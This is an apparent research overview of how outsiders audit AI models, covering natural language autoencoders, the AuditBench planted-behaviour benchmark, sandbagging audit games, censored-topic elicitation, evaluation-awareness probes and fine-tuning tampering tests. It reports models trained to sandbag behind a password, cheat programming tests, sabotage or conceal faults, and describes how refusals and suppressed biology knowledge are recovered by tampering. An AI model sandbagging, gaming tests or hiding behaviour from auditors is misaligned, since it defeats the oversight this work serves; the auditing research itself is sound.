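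Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the Haiku audit to an agent run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could find the root cause without any training data, using an NLA and ordinary conversation with the model. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA was trained only on generic text. Adding an SAE trained on the same text did not reliably help.

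This result warrants caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but never reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have picked that layer. They also changed an existing grading rule to give more credit for evidence from internals, although they checked the new rule against 22 reports graded by hand. The NLA also helped an agent that could search all of the training data, but it added nothing when the agent could search only the part that contained the Oxford study, where searching alone worked well.

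### Invented details and private codes

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one explanation mentioned a specific historical source that the passage never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They could check only claims about the input, because there is no text to compare with a description of what the model "suspects" or "plans".

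Reconstructing an activation well from its explanation doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation may contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a nickname can pick out a person without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result that fits their argument, in which explanations from a system by Chalnev picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation using learned weights, were better at sorting those same activations into categories.

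The two copies could also develop a private code, where false wording helps the reconstructor because both copies learned it together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which makes a code that depends on exact wording unlikely. But a false claim would survive translation, so these tests can't rule out every kind of code.

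Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks that resemble audits. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but some fell over the next 400, even though reconstruction kept improving. Adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the explanations considerably more accurate. Using this reward throughout training made them vague.

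Their tests also raise the question of whether an auditor needs the internals. Qwen3-8B guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the essay itself, so the NLA had revealed information that Qwen could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better by just reading the essay than Qwen did with either. When the evidence is already in the text, having a stronger model read it may therefore be more useful than examining the internals. Bazzani and Mossing also cite research by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other white-box methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

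### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained a milder and a stronger version of each model's refusal to confess, which made 56 models in total. They released these models and versions based on Qwen 3 14B, with the training data and auditing software.

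An agent powered by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model in the ordinary way, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end it could name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
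| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, with the agent writing its own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

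Extra information distracted the agent. When the agent pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the auditor finds. In one case, a model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. An SAE produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this strong clue but asked general questions about puzzles.

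The gap affected black-box tools too. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text continuation was available, the agent never used it. This technique was the best tool in the study when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it.

Access to internals made a real difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with an SAE, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. It also succeeded in 15 runs by forcing the start of the model's reply, which doesn't require access to internals.

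AuditBench probably understates what a good auditor could do with white-box tools today. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the group thinks the gap may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark also predates NLAs. Still, it suggests that open weights may help auditors most simply by letting them control the exact text the model receives. Auditors need that control to force the start of a reply or drop the chat format. Endpoints for closed models often don't allow this, but anyone running a downloaded copy can do it.

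### Models that hide what they can do

A harder case for auditors is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at AISI in which auditors received five models and had to say which were sandbagging. Two were, including Cedar, a Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password.

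The auditors had 160 person-hours, the full weights and permission to use any method except training. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than they would have got on average by guessing. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The auditors did not trust the white-box warning they had. Linear probes for deception flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged a harmless model that its makers had trained to overuse double negatives in order to set off false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, the auditors identified Cedar and got two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues later tried SAEs and other methods, already knowing the answers, and found no strong evidence that these would have won the game.

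This was close to a worst case, because the models' builders were trying to fool the auditors. At the other extreme, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined two harmless models and three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. They identified all five correctly. How hard a fault is to find seems to depend at least as much on how well the model hides it as on the auditor's tools.

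### Withheld topics as a natural test

All these faults were planted, and critics object that planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues accept that this may be true of their own models, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested one white-box tool on clinical models with planted biases. The tool revealed less about gender-biased models that had kept more of their general chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more about racially biased models that were more accurate (+0.49). An auditing tool's score therefore depends partly on how the test models were built.

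Auditors can test their methods on Chinese open-weight models, which have a fault that no auditor planted. Their developers trained them to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer truthfully, so they must have the knowledge. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such subjects, compiled more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers might include, and put the questions to two Qwen3 models.

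Simple methods worked best. One was to show the model 16 truthful answers on other subjects before asking the question. Another was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects also helped, raising the share of facts that the smaller model revealed across ten attempts per question from 26% to 73%. The two prompting methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. No method removed all the false answers.

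Reading the models' internals added little. To detect false answers, the researchers either trained a probe on a model's activations or showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Asking worked better on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one, though the probe took less compute to run. Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) features reflected words already in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that SAEs helped.

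The natural fault was not obviously harder to expose than the planted ones, and prompting beat white-box tools in both cases. But the ranking of individual methods changed. Having the model write the user's turn was among the best techniques in AuditBench but made the Qwen3 models less honest than doing nothing. An auditor who chose a method based only on results from the planted models might have picked that one.

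Casademunt and colleagues also had an advantage over an ordinary auditor, because they knew which subjects to ask about. Their results show how to extract information that a model withholds, which is easier than discovering that it withholds something. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) addresses discovery by searching for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. In a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found that the model's written reasoning often stopped as soon as it began. In a balanced set of 300 replies, the reasoning stopped early in 96% of refusals, but only 60% of the replies with an early stop were refusals. When the researchers forced the reasoning to stop, the model refused only three of 100 requests, which suggests that an early stop is a useful warning sign but doesn't cause most refusals.

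Internal evidence can also be too general to predict what a model will do. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that several models detected politically sensitive content internally but responded to it very differently. When the researchers asked in Chinese, Qwen gave the Communist Party's framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek in 78%, while Z.ai's GLM was mostly accurate. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or deflected the same questions in Chinese. An auditor who only read the activations, or only asked in English, would have missed these differences.

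### Signs that a model recognises a test

Internals may be more useful for detecting whether a model recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens in each transcript from 16 sets of tests on Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a transcript if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% on ten of the sets, and on seven of those Claude's own text never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions the share was 4%, from two conversations that really were about designing tests.

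The rates rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards or away from test recognition. Rewriting the test prompts to look more natural also tended to lower them. But the measure can miss cases. In a staged blackmail scenario, it detected recognition less often than Claude expressed it in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. Šekrst and Geld also object that the NLA might be detecting that a prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief that it is a test. Either would produce the same pattern, but the difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether clean results carry over to normal use.

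On open-weight models, anybody can investigate this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained linear probes on 35 of them and found a strong internal difference between tests and normal use, typically clearest about halfway through the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies similar probes to six, the largest with 49 billion parameters. To see whether a model acts on the difference, a researcher can add the direction *v* that separates the two kinds of text to an activation *a*:

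$$a' = a + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength. In the study of 35 models, doing this at one layer barely changed behaviour in the three models it reports. Its main experiments change several layers at once, because one layer may be too little to matter. A probe can thus show that a model represents the difference, but an auditor needs a further experiment to show that this affects what the model does.

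### Which results outsiders can repeat

Outsiders need Anthropic's help to repeat its NLA results on Claude, because they require Claude's activations. Even an experiment that looks repeatable through Anthropic's public service may not be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward and then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number in their own setup, but they could not reproduce this through the public service.

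The training code for NLAs is public, as are finished NLAs for some open-weight models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists two that people can use through Neuronpedia, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The default limit is 120 requests an hour at up to 16 tokens each, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes more than five hours. Lin and Chanin also list SAEs for eight Qwen and OLMo models of up to 32 billion parameters. Together with AuditBench and the public copy of the Haiku experiment, these resources let outsiders check many claims about the tools themselves.

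An obvious next experiment is to run the public Llama NLA on that copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. But the public NLA reads layer 53 of 80, about two-thirds of the way through, and at that depth the Haiku NLA's output never mentioned reward models. An auditor might have to train a new NLA nearer the middle. The main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

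The largest open-weight models require far more hardware. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. Training a verbaliser the size of K3 and a reconstructor two-thirds as large would take about 75 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 260 B300 chips. LoRA would considerably reduce the memory needed, but the auditor would then have to check that the resulting explanations were still good.

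## Testing how dangerous a model becomes after fine-tuning

For open-weight models, the most important claim to check independently is that a model stays below some level of danger even after other people modify it. An auditor can't settle this by reading the released model's activations, because a modified copy computes different ones. The auditor has to modify the model and measure the result, which researchers call a *tampering test*. Anyone with the weights can attempt one, but if they fail to make the model dangerous, how much that shows depends on their skill, data and computing power.

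### What prompting misses

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's 501-billion-parameter open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure applies to the version Reflection released, and someone who retrains Beam could get a very different rate. Even for the released version, testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

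In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much testing a model with prompts alone can miss. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and saved eight copies at different points in each method's training. They added one copy made by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then attacked each copy with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, and scored it on a multiple-choice biology exam where guessing gets 25%. The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods.

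| Suppression method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who only prompted the copy trained with Representation Rerouting would have concluded that it contained almost no knowledge of hazardous biology. Tampering restored most of that knowledge. The copy trained with Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering much better, but the training left it barely able to write fluently.

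The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 copies. AISI also ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 copies. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract, which makes it useful for closed models too.

The counts overstate the evidence, because all 65 copies descend from one small model and 64 of them are snapshots from eight methods. In the first row of the table, where nobody had suppressed anything, tampering did no better than prompting. These attacks seem mainly to recover knowledge a model already has, and teaching it new skills is a different and more expensive job.

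### How the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much a model's safeguards are holding back. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$E = a \times c,$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam related to weapons or hacking and *c* is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The *safety gap* is *E* after the tester removes the safeguards minus *E* before.

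Accuracy on the biology exam rose with model size, from about 55% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while modified copies answered up to 95%. If a modified copy answered 95% of requests, *E* would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, *E* was below 0.05 for nearly all the models, so a tester who examined only the released versions would have rated the largest model about as safe as the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

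Much of this growth follows from the formula. Once a copy answers nearly everything, *E* is little more than its exam score, and larger models do better on exams. The scale also starts too high, because a model that answers every request would score 0.25 by guessing, even if it knew nothing. The exam questions are harmless, so a good score doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through building a weapon. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less so in the larger models. The measure is better for comparing models than for deciding whether any one of them is dangerous.

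Hardware also limits the toolkit. It can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100 chips, and FAR.AI had to write separate code for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Kimi K3 is far too large for the toolkit.

### Risk compared with existing models

An attacker can choose from every model already available. If one of them gives the same help, a new release adds little, so developers often report *marginal risk*, the increase over what people can already get:

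$$\Delta = S_{\text{new}} - \max_j S_j.$$

Here *S* is a model's score on a test of dangerous ability after the most effective modification the testers could make, and *j* runs over the existing models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this comparison and consider fine-tuning tests necessary before release. They wrote the framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They also note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

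Small increases can still add up. If each of ten releases scores three points above the previous best, every developer can truthfully report a small Δ while the best available score rises by 30 points. Tse and colleagues warned about this, as did OpenAI's researchers when they tested gpt-oss. A developer can use marginal risk to judge whether one release makes much difference, but somebody also has to set an absolute limit.

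### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion parameters, for biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one copy that no longer refused requests and trained others further in each subject. They did not test AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's policy tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the "High" threshold for that risk.

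In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as one comparison. The others were three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the human expert baseline of 20%. It scored below the expert baseline of 54% for finding errors in laboratory protocols. In four further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models,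 but mostly by small margins. Its lead was clearest on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than its competitors.

Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. Training on 264 puzzles from security competitions barely changed the model's score on harder professional ones, which stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. The released model had never refused these tasks and, like the unmodified Llama, had little hidden ability for tampering to uncover. It mostly failed because it managed time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

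OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights. In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wallace and colleagues say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. That claim about harm goes beyond the tests, which measured ability.

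The claim that gpt-oss adds little to the risk from existing open-weight models is fairly well supported. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss stays below OpenAI's High threshold is weaker because it relies on o3 as a stand-in for that threshold. METR describes o3 as close to High in biology, since it had beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four tests. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area. Fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the threshold, and outsiders can't determine the size of the gap.

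### What METR reviewed

METR examined the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that also required OpenAI to approve what METR published. OpenAI shared an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a fine-tuned model. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method, so METR gave its advice without results from the model OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI considered only suggestions that concerned testing for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days.

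METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. In response, OpenAI fixed a version of the laboratory-protocol test that had overstated performance, reran every model on it, and added training data that more closely resembled the test. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because it leaves out one that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI acted on five of the seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's ability, but on only two of the six for additional tests.

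The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed matters most to outside auditors. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. If an outsider fine-tuned gpt-oss and the model scored 60% on the protocol test, above the expert baseline, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether that refuted the company's claim.

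METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

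### Who can repeat the test

Anyone can download gpt-oss, but repeating the study is much harder. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and some internal data, and they started from a near-final checkpoint instead of the released weights. They did not release the fine-tuned copies. An outsider can run the public tests on the released model but has to build the training setup from scratch. If the resulting model is weaker than OpenAI's, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was better at fine-tuning.

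No outside group appears to have published a full repeat of OpenAI's study, and OpenAI did not say what the study cost. Renting chips may not be the main obstacle. Fully fine-tuning 120 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes about 1.9 TB of memory before activations, which fits on one machine with eight B300 chips. A million dollars would rent that machine for about 16 months at $87 an hour. Specialist data and people who know how to run this kind of training are harder to get. An auditor who succeeded would also have created a dangerous model that they couldn't safely share with anyone who wanted to check the result.

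Removing a model's refusals is the easier part of this testing, and many people have done it. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, hundreds of copies of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. They show that its refusals can be removed, but not how much harm the copies could help someone do.

Thinking Machines' test of its two Inkling models is the closest parallel to OpenAI's from another developer. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than existing open-weight models did. The post contains no scores or costs. It describes training the models to comply, not to become more skilled, so the test seems to cover a weaker attacker than OpenAI's did. FAR.AI, one of four outside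 organisations with early access, tested Inkling for dangerous abilities before the release.

Outsiders have also used tampering to challenge a safety measure independently. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, filter dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests of such models by researchers from five organisations, who found that harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and that others can recover it by fine-tuning the model or probing its internals. Casper and colleagues report a similar pattern for language models, where defences against tampering tend to look stronger in their inventors' tests than in other people's. This is a good reason not to leave these tests to developers, even if outsiders can run only a smaller version.

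### What a limited test can establish

Tampering with a model, like prompting it, can only give a lower bound on what attackers could extract, because testers who put in more effort might have got further. Fine-tuning usually gives a higher lower bound than prompting does. Tse and colleagues' claim that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound is therefore too strong.

A developer can make the narrower claim that a team with a stated level of skill, data and money would not raise this model's score above a stated level. If testers with at least those resources try hard and fail, their failure is direct evidence for the claim. An outsider who exceeds that score with fewer resources refutes it. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to designing buildings for several times their expected load, which suggests that testers should have more resources than the attackers they are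 worried about. OpenAI partly followed this principle by using its best internal training methods, which few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the material OpenAI had filtered from the original training data might have made the model more capable.

The attacker's computing budget can determine which of two models looks safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the success rate of prompt attacks against the computing power the attacker uses. Under one attack, a model with extra safety training was easier to break than its base version at small budgets and harder at large ones. Under another, the final success rates on the two versions were similar, 86% and 83%, but reaching 50% took about 16% more computing power on the safety-trained version. A developer that reports results at only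 one budget could hide either pattern.

Most developers don't describe their imagined attacker in enough detail for anyone to choose a budget for the test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that four described no attacker for either weapons or hacking. One of the most specific descriptions, from the start-up Magic, was of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang suggests that developers state an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing of this kind.

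The test should match the strongest group that might plausibly modify the model and publish the result, so its budget should not be based on what a typical misuser could afford. Tse and colleagues point out that one well-funded team can release a modified model for everyone else to download.

Any report of this result should also say when the test was done. The gpt-oss weights will stay available while training methods, tools and public data improve, so OpenAI's 2025 test becomes a weaker guide to what somebody could do with them. But stronger open-weight models also keep appearing, which probably makes gpt-oss's marginal risk smaller. A developer can therefore become more confident that an old release adds little to the danger, even while becoming less sure that it remains below a fixed threshold.

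## Verifying how a model was trained

Moonshot says it filtered cyber-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. No test of the finished weights can confirm this, because the filtering would have happened before training. If K3.1 Pro is bad at hacking, the filter may be the reason, but Moonshot could also have suppressed the knowledge afterwards, as researchers did with biology in Llama 3 8B, or trained the model on less code overall. If fine-tuning brought the knowledge back quickly, that would be a clue that it had been suppressed rather than filtered out, but it wouldn't show which documents Moonshot removed.

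Auditors usually need more than the weights to check claims about which data a developer used or when a behaviour first appeared. Even with the data, the code and the earlier checkpoints, they may have to trust the developer's claim that the published recipe produced the published weights.

### What the weights reveal about training data

The usual way to guess whether a model trained on a particular text is *membership inference*. A model tends to give text from its training data a higher probability than similar text it never processed. The auditor computes the average improbability per token,

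$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

and compares it with the value for similar texts that the developer can't have used, such as ones written after training ended. An unusually low value suggests that *x* was in the data. But one document among trillions of tokens leaves a faint trace, and plain or repetitive text gets a low value anyway.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how openness affects the security of language models. It reports that membership inference is generally weak against large pretrained models, though stronger against fine-tuned ones, and that access to the weights strengthens it only slightly. An auditor can sometimes show that a text was in the training data by getting the model to reproduce it word for word, which researchers have also done with closed models. There is no equivalent way to show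 that a text was absent, which is what a developer claims when it says it filtered something out.

An auditor who has the training data can search it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of looking for benchmark questions, which would show whether a high score might come from memorization. If the developer also publishes the unfiltered data and the filter, an auditor can rerun the filter, count what it removed and read a sample of what it let through.

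### What fully open families release

Zingg and colleagues list 13 model families that were "fully transparent" as of October 2026. Their standard is a little looser than the one for a fully open model. A developer has to publish the weights, the code, and all or most of the data, but intermediate checkpoints are optional. The table covers five of these families.

| Family | Developer | Released besides the weights | Limits for an auditor |
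|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Ai2, an American nonprofit | Data, code and checkpoints | The newest suite, Olmicro, stops at 2.7 billion parameters |
| Marin | Open Athena, an American nonprofit | Data recipe, code, checkpoints, live training logs | The developer can change the data mix partway through a run |
| Apertus 1.5 | A Swiss public project | Data and code | Models wrote some of the data for its alignment stage, and a model helped to score it |
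| Nemotron 3 | Nvidia | Most of the data, and code | Nvidia lacks the right to redistribute some of the data |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | Nearly all of the data, and code | A small fraction of the data is private |

Some developers release a list of web addresses instead of the training texts. Whoever controls those pages can change or delete them, so an auditor may not see what the model trained on.

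Fully open models also trail the best open-weight ones. Marin's Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, came out in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's developers put it at about the level of gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Marin's next model has 535 billion parameters. On 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, it finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

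Before a big run, Marin also publishes a forecast of how well the model will predict text, then shows the training live. This practice is unusual and may help auditors. The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model came from runs 300 times smaller (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), and the team also documented the architecture and data publicly (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Two earlier Marin runs landed within 1% of their forecasts, so a developer who secretly used very different data would probably miss theirs. But the forecast can't detect small additions, because a thousand extra documents of average length would make up less than a ten-millionth of 18 trillion tokens.

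The live record also shows why a recipe published at launch isn't enough. Dial's plot of the run marks an update to the data mix, a second phase of the mix, two increases in the length of text the model could handle, and a change in how the chips exchanged data. An auditor would need the details of each change.

### Tracing a behaviour through checkpoints

Checkpoints let an auditor find out when a behaviour appeared. For example, OPEN-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, was trained for 80,957 steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 810 in all. If the behaviour stays once it has appeared, the auditor can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the run that can't contain the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to narrow the change down to a single stretch of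 100 steps.

For most of the run, the stretch between two checkpoints covers about 472 million tokens, or roughly 350,000 documents. The auditor can search those documents for a likely cause, then restart from the earlier checkpoint with the suspicious ones replaced. If the behaviour no longer appears, the replaced documents probably helped to cause it. At the speed Gensyn measured for ordinary training software, repeating the stretch would take 27 minutes on a machine with eight H100 chips. The replacements should be the same length as the originals, because the training program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into fixed windows, so a change in length shifts everything after it.

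Many behaviours emerge gradually, which means the auditor has to test more checkpoints and choose a threshold. The method also works less well for refusals. Developers mostly teach these after pretraining, so the auditor needs the checkpoints and data from that later stage, when developers often use *reinforcement learning* (RL), training that rewards good answers. Feuer notes that very little high-quality RL data is public. If the model wrote its own practice answers during RL, an auditor would want those too.

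Ai2 designed Olmicro for this kind of work. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that share an architecture and a training recipe, so researchers can see whether a behaviour appears earlier or later as models grow. Researchers can also branch off from a checkpoint to try a different recipe. The suite is meant to succeed Pythia, which dates from 2023. For larger models, Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with what it calls the "entire model flow", including a way to trace outputs back to training data.

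Ai2 says its open releases have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, trace the origins of a model's reasoning, and detect reuse of human-written text. All of these would be harder to study with final weights alone. However, Olmicro's largest model has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so dangerous abilities that appear only in large models won't show up in its checkpoints.

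### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

An auditor who has the full recipe could try to verify it by training the model again, if they can afford it. The resulting weights would almost certainly differ from the developer's, even if both had followed the recipe exactly.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The same thing happens in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, where 256 + 1 + 1 is either 256 or 258, depending on the order.

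Training a model involves computing many long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of processors and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of machines, and a different order can change the result slightly. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine but not on a different one. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so small differences carry forward and can grow.

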